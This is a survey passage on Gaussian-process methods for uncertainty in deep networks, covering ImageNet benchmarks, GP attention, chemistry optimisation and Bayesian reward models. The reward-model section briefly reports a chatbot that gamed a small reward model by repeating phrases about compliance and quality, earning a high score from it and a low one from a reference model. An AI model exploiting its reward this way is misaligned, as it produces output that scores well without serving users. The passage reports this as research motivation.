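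*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* tested a GP built around a trained network by sampling from the linearized Laplace posterior of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The GP had the best joint log-likelihood at one of two regularization strengths, while ensembles had the best log-likelihood on separate predictions. DKL appears to have no published joint score on ImageNet, so its ability to model dependence between predictions at that scale remains untested.

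### Predictive correlations

In regression, one can examine the correlations directly. The GP from the first worked example, with observations at 0 and 1, has variance 0.880 at $x=2.5$. Suppose we want to predict the function there and can take one more measurement, at either $x=-1$ or $x=2$. The variance is 0.614 at both points, so variance alone gives no reason to prefer one. But measuring at 2 would lower the variance at 2.5 to 0.255, while measuring at −1 would lower it only to 0.876.

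*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) tested how well Bayesian regression models estimate correlations between predictions at different inputs. It found that joint log-likelihood on random batches depended mostly on the individual predictions. The paper proposed the cross-normalized log-likelihood, which gives every model the means and variances of a reference model, so only the correlations differ. This metric uses batches of five inputs whose predictions are highly correlated under the reference model, and each model serves as the reference in turn.

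They also ran experiments on transductive active learning, in which a model chooses training points to improve predictions at known test inputs, as in the example above. To isolate the quality of the choices, they varied the model that chose the points and kept the model that made the predictions the same. The table gives average ranks on UCI datasets, where 0 is best and 6 is worst.

| Model | Rank, correlations | Rank, test error after active learning |
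|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.82 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 1.91 | 3.3 |
| GP with RBF kernel | 2.02 | 2.5 |
| Functional variational network | 2.28 | 2.1 |
| Variational weights, correlated | 3.88 | 3.8 |
| Variational weights, independent | 4.36 | 4.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.73 | 3.1 |

The functional variational network, Sun and colleagues' method from the previous section, is the closest to a GP hybrid. The version tested learns 400 cosine features and applies Bayesian linear regression to them. It came close to the GP on correlations and did slightly better in active learning, so learning features does not necessarily ruin the correlations. But the datasets were small and tabular, and Wang and colleagues did not test standard DKL or deep GPs.

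The ensemble ranked well on correlations, but it may not do so with the usual five networks. For unrelated outputs, the typical error in an estimated correlation rises from about 0.1 with 100 networks to 0.5 with five. Dropout had the worst correlations even though its separate predictions had good likelihoods.

### Testing through decisions

Decision tests measure uncertainty by the results of acting on it. In a bandit problem, Thompson sampling draws one function from the posterior, takes the action that is best under it, and observes only that action's reward. A model that captures correlations between actions can use each reward to update its predictions for similar actions, while one that treats actions as unrelated has to learn about them one at a time. Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, benefits from correlations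 in the same way.

Osband and colleagues ran Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps on problems with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. Regret, or lost reward, correlated strongly with joint loss on the testbed but not significantly with loss on separate predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) also found that better joint predictions were associated with better decisions.

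A decision test is informative about a model's correlations only if the decisions depend on them. Wang and colleagues found that active learning based on variance alone tended to pick points at the edges of the input space, and its success was unrelated to how accurate the variances were. With transductive selection, success had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the estimated correlations.

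Even then, the result depends partly on the rule for choosing actions, and retraining after each round takes a lot of computation. Joint loss is more practical for routine comparisons. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which is about choosing what data to label, uses joint loss with dyadic batches of ten.

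## Evidence from large image classification

ImageNet is the main large-scale test of GP output layers, and the published results conflict. Liu and colleagues found that SNGP kept an ordinary network's accuracy and beat a deep ensemble on calibration error. Four years later, Hofman and colleagues found that SNGP did worse than an ordinary network at ranking its own errors and at detecting unfamiliar images. Both groups used ResNet-50.

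### SNGP's original results

Liu and colleagues tested on clean images and on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the test set, and averaged each result over ten random seeds. Each cell below gives the score on clean images, then the score on corrupted images.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.2%, 40.5% | 0.032, 0.103 | 0.939, 3.21 |
| Spectral normalization only | 76.4%, 40.6% | 0.079, 0.074 | 0.960, 3.14 |
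| GP layer only | 76.0%, 41.3% | 0.017, 0.049 | 0.930, 3.06 |
| SNGP (both) | 76.1%, 41.1% | 0.013, 0.045 | 0.930, 3.03 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6%, 42.4% | 0.026, 0.046 | 0.919, 2.96 |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9%, 44.9% | 0.017, 0.047 | 0.857, 2.82 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | 78.1%, 44.9% | 0.039, 0.050 | 0.851, 2.77 |

SNGP is almost as accurate as the ordinary network and has less than half its ECE. SNGP's ECE is also lower than the ensemble's, by 0.004 on clean images and by 0.002 on corrupted images, where the difference is well within SNGP's reported variation of 0.012. The ensemble has better accuracy and NLL on both clean and corrupted images. Its NLL on clean images corresponds to a typical probability of 42% for the correct class, compared with 39% for both SNGP and the ordinary network.

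As on CIFAR-10, the GP layer accounts for most of the improvement. Spectral normalization alone worsened ECE on clean images and improved it on corrupted ones, as one would expect if it simply made the network less confident everywhere.

The tuned signal variance may again explain part of the gain, since ECE fell sharply while NLL hardly changed, and the ordinary network had no tuned temperature.

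The SNGP ensemble has three times the ECE of a single SNGP, because averaging the predictions of well-calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident. The highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, so the ensemble is at most as confident as its members are on average, while its accuracy is higher. If each member's average confidence matched its accuracy of 76.1%, the ensemble's confidence would be at most 76.1% and its accuracy 78.1%, giving an ECE of at least 0.02.

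On ImageNet, SNGP also computes its covariance differently. Instead of adding up every training image's contribution, it keeps a moving average of the batch totals:

$$\Sigma_t^{-1} = 0.999\,\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1} + 0.001\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

As written, this settles near the total for one average batch, whereas Liu and colleagues describe it as approaching the total over the whole dataset, which is about 5,000 times larger with batches of 256 images. The smaller total helps avoid variance starvation, but the absolute size of the variance no longer reflects how much data the model has seen, so the tuned signal variance has to compensate.

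### Label noise and larger models

More training images would not remove all uncertainty about ImageNet labels. The dataset includes about 100 dog breeds, for example, and people often confuse them. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, added a model of this noise to SNGP. Their heteroscedastic SNGP (the word means that the noise varies with the input) computes the logits as

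$$u(x) = f(x) + d(x)\odot\varepsilon + V(x)\,\eta$$

where $f$ is SNGP's GP and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The vector $d(x)$ sets the size of the independent noise for each class. The matrix $V(x)$ has one row per class and a small number of columns, $R$, and it lets the noise in similar classes vary together. SNGP's shared covariance can't represent such correlations. The method calculates $d$ and $V$ from the same features as the GP, draws samples of $u$ and averages their class probabilities.

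The noise model needs its own approximation for ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 21,843 classes. A full noise covariance would have 477 million entries per image. With $R=15$, $V(x)$ has only about 328,000 entries, but a linear layer that calculated them from 2,048 features would still need 671 million weights. A smaller version learns one matrix for all images, and the network rescales its rows for each image. This takes about 45 million weights.

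Fortuin and colleagues report that the combined model outperformed both SNGP and the noise model alone on some difficult datasets, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. They count these images as out-of-distribution, but the images belong to the training classes, so the gains show robustness to changed conditions rather than detection of unfamiliar objects. Like Liu and colleagues, they build an ensemble to account for uncertainty about the features.

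In 2022, Dustin Tran and colleagues applied output layers of this kind to larger models with Plex, a set of extensions for pretrained transformers. They tested models with up to a billion parameters on a wide range of reliability tasks and reported large improvements. But Plex also uses an efficient form of ensembling, so its overall results don't show how much a GP layer contributes.

### The probly benchmark

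Hofman and colleagues evaluated 23 methods with their software library, probly, using three runs of each. The selective prediction score is again the average accuracy across abstention rates. The near-OOD score averages AUROCs on SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs that people checked individually to confirm they contained no ImageNet objects. The far-OOD score uses wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures.

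| Method | Selective prediction | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ensemble, credal scoring | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

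SNGP performed worse than the ordinary network on all three tests, by more than the variation between runs. On selective prediction, its average error was 10.8%, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network.

The Laplace approximation is the strongest GP-related method in the table. It matched the ensemble on unfamiliar images but fell below the ordinary network on selective prediction. Temperature scaling alone, which adds no posterior, produced more than half of the Laplace approximation's far-OOD gain over the ordinary network.

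The ensemble is weaker than a usual deep ensemble because its ten members all started from the same pretrained weights and differ only through the randomness of further training. Its near-OOD score also depends on how one measures the members' disagreement. Credal scoring takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the same ten networks gives each class, then measures how much entropy can vary within those limits. This raised the score from 0.783 to 0.800, a larger gain than the ensemble's advantage over the ordinary network.

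The benchmark does not include a standard DKL model or DUE, which probly did not yet support.

### Active learning

In their active-learning tests, Hofman and colleagues began with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used each model to choose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds, retraining a ResNet-18 every time. They also used two tabular datasets, one of letters described by numerical features and one of synthetic points. They scored each model by its average test accuracy over all rounds.

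| Model and selection rule | CIFAR-10 | Letters | Synthetic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random selection | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.875 |
| Ordinary network, smallest margin | 0.815 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| SNGP, epistemic uncertainty | 0.739 | 0.286 | 0.649 |
| Variational last layer, epistemic uncertainty | 0.824 | 0.934 | 0.818 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.843 | 0.960 | 0.783 |

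The margin is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, so it needs only an ordinary network's output.

SNGP did worse than an ordinary network that chose examples at random, but this does not prove that SNGP's choices were worse than random, because the score also depends on how well each model learns from its labels. On the letters, SNGP averaged only 28.6% accuracy, while the ordinary network reached 93.4% with randomly chosen examples. Poor selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which suggests a failure in training. A cleaner test would use the same predicting model throughout, as Wang, Sun and Grosse did.

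Epistemic uncertainty was not clearly the best guide for other methods either. Total uncertainty, which also includes label noise, usually did as well or better. Hofman and colleagues suggest that total uncertainty directs labelling towards the boundaries between classes.

### Why the studies disagree

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues reported accuracy, calibration and NLL, whereas Hofman and colleagues tested how well uncertainty ranks images. Their results don't directly contradict each other, because a model can have a low ECE and still rank its errors badly.

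The selective prediction score also depends on accuracy. For a model with accuracy $A$, a random ranking scores $A$ on average, and a perfect ranking scores $A + A\log(1/A)$. At SNGP's original accuracy of 76.1%, these scores are 0.761 and 0.969. A lower score can therefore come from more errors, a worse ranking or both.

Different metrics can't fully explain the disagreement between the studies, because their results also conflict on CIFAR-10, where both measured OOD detection. With house numbers as the OOD data, SNGP's AUROC was 0.960 in Liu and colleagues' tests, above the ordinary network's, but only 0.884 in Hofman and colleagues' tests. SNGP's average AUROC over Hofman and colleagues' far-OOD datasets was also below the ordinary network's (0.884 against 0.912).

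The training procedure may have put SNGP at a disadvantage on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues started from standard pretrained weights and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. In that time, SNGP's new output layer had to learn all 1,000 classes while the network below it adjusted to limits that were absent during pretraining. The ordinary network faced neither problem. But SNGP also did worse on CIFAR-10, where the models were trained from scratch for 200 epochs, so short fine-tuning is at most part of the explanation.

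The norm limit is an unlikely cause, since both groups set it to 6. DDU also uses spectral normalization, and its selective prediction relies on ordinary softmax entropy. It scores 0.928, almost the same as the ordinary network. If DDU used a similar norm limit, the problem is probably in SNGP's output layer or its settings.

Those settings differed considerably. The best signal variances for Liu and colleagues' single models ranged from 0.001 on DNA sequences to 20 on CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues generally took settings from the original papers, and they list no tuned signal variance for SNGP. On ImageNet they drew the random frequencies with a standard deviation of 0.05, equivalent to a lengthscale of 20, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend 2. Neither lengthscale is wrong in itself, because the right one depends on the scale of the features. But a poor match would make the kernel treat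 nearly all images as the same or nearly all as unrelated.

Hofman and colleagues also tested how the choice of uncertainty measure affects the results. They drew samples from each model and used three measures to split its total uncertainty into the average uncertainty within samples and the disagreement between samples. The table gives average AUROCs on the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

| Measure of disagreement | SNGP, near and far | Deep ensemble, near and far |
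|---|---|---|
| Entropy (used in the benchmark) | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.78, 0.82 |
| Squared difference in probabilities | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.79 |
| Change in the most likely class | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.72, 0.76 |

The last measure is zero whenever all samples agree on the most likely class. SNGP's scores near 0.5 therefore suggest that its samples nearly always agreed, even on unfamiliar images. Variance starvation could produce this pattern if the program summed the contributions of all the training images. This explanation is untested because the benchmark doesn't report the variances.

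The ordinary network has no disagreement between samples to measure, so its score must come from its class probabilities. Liu and colleagues scored SNGP by its highest class probability too. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how well SNGP would detect unfamiliar images in ordinary use.

In another ImageNet benchmark, from 2024, Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues found that no method they tested produced distinct estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice. A low score for the epistemic estimate may therefore result from poor separation of the two, and not only from a poor posterior.

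### A comparison with separate tuning

In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) gave more training and separate tuning to three methods: SNGP, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a heteroscedastic network without a GP. They started from pretrained networks, trained each combination of method and output function for 50 epochs, and chose its settings with ten rounds of automated search.

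Their main aim was to replace the softmax, because its average over Gaussian logits has no closed form. The standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ does have one. For a logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(u)] = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

With a mean of 1, the probability is 0.84 if the variance is 0 and 0.69 if it is 3. The method calculates this probability for every class and divides each by their sum, which is a further approximation. In training, it treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A variant replaces $\Phi$ with the logistic sigmoid and uses an approximate formula. The table gives the results for a small vision transformer on ImageNet.

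| Method | Softmax, accuracy and NLL | Normal CDF, accuracy and NLL | Sigmoid, accuracy and NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 78.9%, 0.867 | 80.7%, 0.770 | 80.0%, 0.812 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 79.6%, 0.820 | 80.7%, 0.796 | 80.1%, 0.795 |
| Heteroscedastic network | 78.6%, 0.871 | 80.5%, 0.791 | 78.7%, 0.882 |

With the softmax, SNGP has a clearly worse NLL than the Laplace approximation, but with the normal CDF it has the best NLL in the table. Changing the output function and loss improved SNGP's NLL by 0.097, about ten times the improvement that Liu and colleagues obtained by adding SNGP to an ordinary ResNet-50, although the models differ. Because the ranking reverses with the output function, it is weak evidence about the GP itself.

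SNGP can score well even when its variance has no effect on the probabilities. Mucsányi and colleagues also tried a closed-form approximation for softmax models that adds half of each logit's variance to its mean. SNGP gives every class the same variance, so this shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. With ResNet-50, this version still reached 78.4% accuracy and an NLL of 0.866, though its ECE was a poor 0.058. An ordinary softmax network in the same paper had an NLL of 0.937. The GP's variance can't explain SNGP's lower NLL, so training and tuning must have played a large part.

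On ResNet-50, the two best-calibrated combinations both used the Laplace approximation, with ECEs of about 0.010 and 0.011. These are close to the 0.013 that Liu and colleagues reported for SNGP, and the Laplace approximation needs neither a spectral limit nor a new kernel. SNGP was also not among the three best combinations at telling mildly corrupted images from clean ones, though even those three had AUROCs of only 0.632 to 0.639. The test is hard, and a low score isn't necessarily a fault, because a classifier may still label a slightly blurred photograph correctly.

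Given these results, the low scores in the probly benchmark probably come partly from its SNGP settings. However, SNGP did not regain its original advantage, since a simpler Laplace approximation performed about as well when both were carefully tuned.

### A Gaussian process over weights

*Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Patane and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-18 with its method, FiD-GP, reached 70.19% accuracy on ImageNet, about what an ordinary ResNet-18 achieves. FiD-GP also cut the number of parameters by 51.6%, to 5.62 million. Despite its name, it does not place a GP on the function from images to labels.

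FiD-GP gives the network's weights a Gaussian prior and summarizes them with a much smaller matrix of inducing weights. The ordinary Gaussian formulas determine the distribution over the full weights given the inducing weights. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution, makes the posterior over the inducing weights more flexible. The mathematics resembles that of an SVGP, but the covariances are between weights rather than between the outputs for two images.

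The result is a Bayesian neural network. Its random weights still produce a distribution over functions, but it has no kernel to compare inputs, so its variance need not return to a prior value for an unfamiliar image.

To detect OOD inputs, the method computes a separate score. It multiplies each layer's features by the gradient of the loss for a provisional label, projects the result onto the space that the inducing weights span, and measures what is left over. With ImageNet as the training data, Lin and colleagues report AUROCs of 99.9% on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. These tests may be easy, because both datasets contain images of 32 by 32 pixels, which look blurred when enlarged to the size an ImageNet network usually takes. Lin and colleagues describe the separation as theoretically guaranteed, but the guarantee depends on a condition they say they cannot rigorously prove, because the unfamiliar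 data are unknown during training.

### Which systems meet the three conditions

None of the systems has met all three conditions for successful scaling on ImageNet.

| System | Competitive accuracy | GP behaviour away from the data | Uncertainty on shifted, unfamiliar and joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Yes, with suitable training | Not shown | Good calibration on corrupted images, weak OOD detection in the one broad benchmark, joint predictions worse than an ensemble's |
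| Heteroscedastic SNGP | Yes | Not shown | Gains on corrupted and difficult images |
| Laplace approximation | Yes | No | Good OOD detection, mixed selective prediction, promising joint predictions |
| FiD-GP | Yes, for ResNet-18 | No, since the Gaussian prior is on the weights | High OOD scores on easy datasets |

SNGP has not yet been shown to meet the condition on the GP itself, which is that the variance approaches its prior value as images become less like the training data. SNGP's norm limit and random features don't guarantee this, but one could measure it directly. The published ImageNet comparisons instead report calibration and rankings, and a model can do well on both without meeting this condition. Plex meets the accuracy condition, but the contribution of its GP layers remains unclear.

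Laplace approximations fail the second condition because their inner-product kernels can assign low variance to unfamiliar images. The evidence for joint predictions comes from a version that linearizes the whole ResNet-50, while the OOD results above come from a separate implementation.

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a deep GP with several GP layers on ImageNet. Xu, Zhao and colleagues went no further than CIFAR-10 in their image experiments, and even there they used a convolutional network to supply the features.

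## Evidence from language models

Researchers have applied GP methods to three language-model tasks. Classification assigns a finished text to one of a fixed set of classes. Scoring gives a whole text a number, such as the quality of a chatbot's answer or the yield of a chemical reaction described in words. Language models train on the third task, next-token prediction, and generate text by repeating it. Nearly all the evidence comes from classification and scoring, where the GP needs only a few outputs.

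### Classifying text

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, using CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot. The model had to identify which of 150 services a request was about and be uncertain about requests that concerned none of them. It trained only on requests about those services.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC, out-of-scope requests |
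|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 3.559 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 3.565 | 0.922 |
| GP layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 3.594 | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 0.014 | 1.218 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.013 | 1.062 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.918 | 0.973 |

Spectral normalization mattered much more here than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The GP layer alone raised the AUROC but tripled the ordinary network's ECE. Adding spectral normalization lowered the ECE to 0.014 and raised the AUROC further. SNGP's small lead over the ensemble in AUROC is within the variation between runs.

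The NLLs are harder to interpret. The ordinary network misclassified 3.5% of valid requests, so if its NLL covered only valid requests, the average penalty per error would be about 100. The NLL presumably also includes out-of-scope requests, for which none of the 150 classes is correct.

Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that SNGP matches a deep ensemble's calibration and out-of-distribution detection with little more computation than a single network. The CLINC results support this, but the probly benchmark on ImageNet does not.

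There is little evidence on GP classifiers for larger language models. The GPT-2 experiment on film reviews, described earlier, tested only familiar text. To detect machine-written text, *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) fits a separate GP classifier to each of several feature sets. It puts an inducing point on every training text, which avoids the error from using too few but limits the method to fairly small datasets.

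### Gaussian processes inside attention

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, pass information between tokens through attention. Each token has three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. A token's output is a weighted average of all the values, with weights that depend on the inner products between its query and every key:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

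Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $D$ is the length of a key.

In 2023, Wenlong Chen and Yingzhen Li replaced the inner product in attention with a kernel, so that the output became the mean of a sparse variational GP and had a variance. Their method, sparse GP attention, uses one inducing point per token, so its computation grows with the cube of the text's length. A version with separate inducing points for the covariance reduces this to quadratic growth.

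In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the computation grow only linearly. They treat the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations and the queries as test inputs. The usual GP formulas then give each output a mean and a variance.

The first worked example can serve as a tiny attention layer, with keys at 0 and 1 and values of 1 and 0.5. The output is 0.776 with a variance of 0.087 for a query at 0.5, and near 0 with a variance near 1 for a query at 4. Ordinary attention weights always sum to 1, so the output for the query at 4 would be 0.509, and ordinary attention would not provide a variance.

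Mahfoozi and colleagues approximate the kernel with 64 random Fourier features per attention head, so the matrix to invert is 64 by 64 however long the text is. They keep only the variance of each token, sample its output from the resulting Gaussian and pass the sample to the next layer. Symmetric kernels force queries and keys to share one set of weights. A second version removes this restriction by linking two correlated GPs.

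All the models in the comparison had five transformer blocks, a width of 128 and four attention heads, with roughly half a million weights outside the word embeddings. The tasks were to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, detect extreme political bias in news articles (Hyperpartisan) and judge the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2). Each cell gives accuracy, then NLL.

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | Hyperpartisan | SST-2 |
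|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 65.4%, 1.483 | 74.4%, 0.538 | 77.5%, 0.599 |
| Ordinary attention, temperature scaling | 65.4%, 1.224 | 74.4%, 0.527 | 77.5%, 0.555 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.2%, 1.388 | 78.5%, 0.558 | 78.1%, 0.535 |
| SNGP | 68.0%, 1.381 | 77.4%, 0.511 | 78.9%, 0.641 |
| Sparse GP attention | 68.0%, 1.291 | 74.9%, 0.548 | 78.5%, 0.592 |
| Random-feature GP attention | 68.2%, 1.316 | 80.0%, 0.501 | 78.9%, 0.546 |
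| Correlated version | 65.1%, 1.643 | 81.5%, 0.415 | 79.0%, 0.532 |

The correlated version did clearly best on Hyperpartisan, a small dataset, but had the worst NLL on 20 Newsgroups. Temperature scaling had the best NLL on that dataset with only one fitted parameter. On SST-2, GP attention and dropout were practically tied. These models were trained from scratch, and their accuracy on SST-2 is far below the about 93% that BERT reached in 2018, so the results may not carry over to pretrained models.

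GP attention also measures a different kind of uncertainty than a GP output layer does. The "training data" in its formulas are the tokens of the current text. Its variance is high when a query is unlike the keys in the same text, whether or not the text resembles anything in the training set. More training examples change this variance only through the learned weights and kernel settings.

### Choosing experiments with a deep kernel

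DKL has worked better in chemistry, where a language model can turn a written description of an experiment into features. Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, use such a deep kernel to decide which reaction to try next:

1. Describe every candidate reaction in words, using a fixed template for the reagents and conditions.
2. Pass the text through a language model to get a feature vector, and optionally through a small learned projection.
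3. Apply a Matérn-5/2 kernel, which gives rougher functions than the squared exponential.
4. Maximize the marginal likelihood of the yields measured so far, adjusting the kernel settings, the projection and part of the language model together.
5. Use the GP's mean and variance to choose the next reaction, measure its yield and return to step 4.

The trainable part of the language model is a set of low-rank adapters (LoRA). They leave each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and add to it a product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

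The main test used 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions divided among five products. These reactions are a common way to join carbon and nitrogen atoms. Each run started with ten reactions of below-median yield and chose 50 more, one at a time. It was scored on the share of the best 5% of reactions it found. Choosing at random would find about 6% of them.

With the language model T5 frozen, the GP found 24%. Training the adapters and projection raised this to 43%, compared with 38% for a GP on a fingerprint that chemists designed for reactions. Ranković and Schwaller also tried 14 frozen representations and found that success correlated at 0.92 with the GP's lengthscale divided by the average distance between points. In the best representations, yield varied smoothly, so one measurement was informative about many other reactions.

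Across 19 chemistry problems, the method ranked first on half and second on the rest. It found more than twice as many top candidates as a method that fine-tunes the language model on squared error and then adds a Laplace approximation. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of joint training, because the kernels differ too. A GP on frozen T5 features also beat the Laplace method with T5 on 85% of the problems.

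The earlier dispute about overfitting applies here, since each run has at most 60 measurements and far more adapter weights. The marginal likelihood favors networks that place reactions with similar yields close together. Ranković and Schwaller consider this an advantage, because it gathers the high-yield reactions into one region for the GP to search. The discovery rates show that the benefit outweighed any overfitting, but they don't show that the variances improved, since better yield predictions alone could explain them.

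### Reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to predict how much people will like it. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a chatbot writes $n$ answers and the program returns the one with the highest reward.

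This procedure tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. If the answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent standard Gaussians, the winner's reward is too high by 2.5 on average with 100 answers, and by 3.9 with 10,000. Answers whose errors tend to be larger are especially likely to win.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from reinforcement learning. After long training against a small reward model, a chatbot produced an answer that repeated phrases about compliance and quality. The small model scored the answer 7.1, while a larger reference model scored it −0.9.

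Their remedy applies the linearized Laplace approximation to the reward model's low-rank adapters. The reward becomes a GP whose mean is the original prediction and whose kernel comes from the adapters alone. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation from the mean. For example, if the penalty is half the variance, an answer with mean reward 5 and variance 4 scores 3, so it loses to an answer with mean reward 4 and variance 0.5, which scores 3.75.

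They tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot that wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In place of human judges, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training pairs and graded the selected answers. Without the penalty, the larger reward model's grades eventually fell as $n$ grew. The penalty reduced this decline considerably. An ensemble of reward models without a Laplace approximation also clearly beat the single model.

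The penalty uses each answer's variance separately, but a choice between two answers depends on the uncertainty in the difference between their rewards. Calculating that uncertainty requires the covariance of the two rewards, as in DUE's treatment comparisons. If both rewards have a variance of 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the difference has a variance of only 0.4. The Laplace posterior contains this covariance, but the selection rule does not use it. The variance is also not guaranteed to be high for unfamiliar answers, because the kernel is an inner product of derivatives.

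Other recent papers change the model or how the uncertainty is used. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to only the last layer of a reward model, which has about 512 parameters, and uses the uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to show people. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over the reward from a few example preferences in the prompt. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward in best-of-$n$ sampling on mathematics and reasoning problems. The penalty can use any measure of unfamiliarity, so good results with it are not in themselves evidence for a GP.

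### Why next-token prediction is harder

A language model may choose among 100,000 tokens or more at every step. As shown earlier, a separate covariance matrix for each token would take hundreds of gigabytes, while a single shared matrix is easy to store.

Sharing the matrix does not reduce the amount of data. With 4,096 features and ten trillion training tokens, there are 2.4 billion tokens per feature, compared with about 1,250 images per feature for SNGP on ImageNet. Variance starvation would remove nearly all the epistemic variance, even for unfamiliar text, unless the tokens leave many directions in feature space almost unused. An inducing-point model would have to summarize the same tokens with perhaps a few thousand points.

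The tokens are also far from independent. A thousand copies of one article contain little more information than one copy, but a GP that counts every token as a new observation would reduce its variance as if each copy added new information.

Dependence matters again when the model writes an answer. All the tokens of an answer should come from the same sampled function, because a model that is wrong about one token is often wrong about the next. Suppose half of the functions in the posterior give each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.99, and the other half give each a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is

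$$\tfrac12\left(0.99^{20}+0.8^{20}\right) = 0.41$$

Drawing a new function for every token would give the whole answer a probability of $0.895^{20}=0.11$. A separate variance for each token therefore cannot give the probability of a whole answer, which requires a joint prediction across tokens.

Even a correct probability for every sequence of tokens does not directly measure uncertainty about the answer, because different sequences can mean the same thing. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) accordingly separates the prompt $x$, the output $y$ and a judge's interpretation $z$. The probability of an interpretation is a sum over every possible output:

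$$p(z|x) = \sum_y p(z|x,y)\,p(y|x)$$

If a model always answers Paris but is equally likely to begin with "Paris", "It" or "The", the entropy of its first token is 1.10 nats and the entropy of its answer is zero. If it always begins with "The capital is" but then spreads its probability over several cities, the first token has zero entropy even though the answer is uncertain.

Some uncertainty comes from the question itself. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that the usual focus on model weights is too narrow, because a clarification or a retrieved document can also reduce uncertainty. They measure how much an extra piece of context $C$ would help by the expected fall in entropy:

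$$H[p(Y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_C\,H[p(Y|x,C)]$$

For example, a model might answer "What is the capital of Georgia?" with Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half. The entropy is 0.69 nats, and it would fall to zero if the user specified the country or the US state. If every function in the posterior gave the same even split, a perfect GP would have no epistemic uncertainty.

### Adding Gaussian processes to a trained language model

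No one appears to have trained a large language model on next-token prediction with a GP output layer or GP attention. Small precedents exist in speech recognition. In 2019, Max Lam and colleagues put GPs inside the cells of a recurrent language model, and in 2021 Boyang Xue and colleagues trained transformer language models with distributions over the weights.

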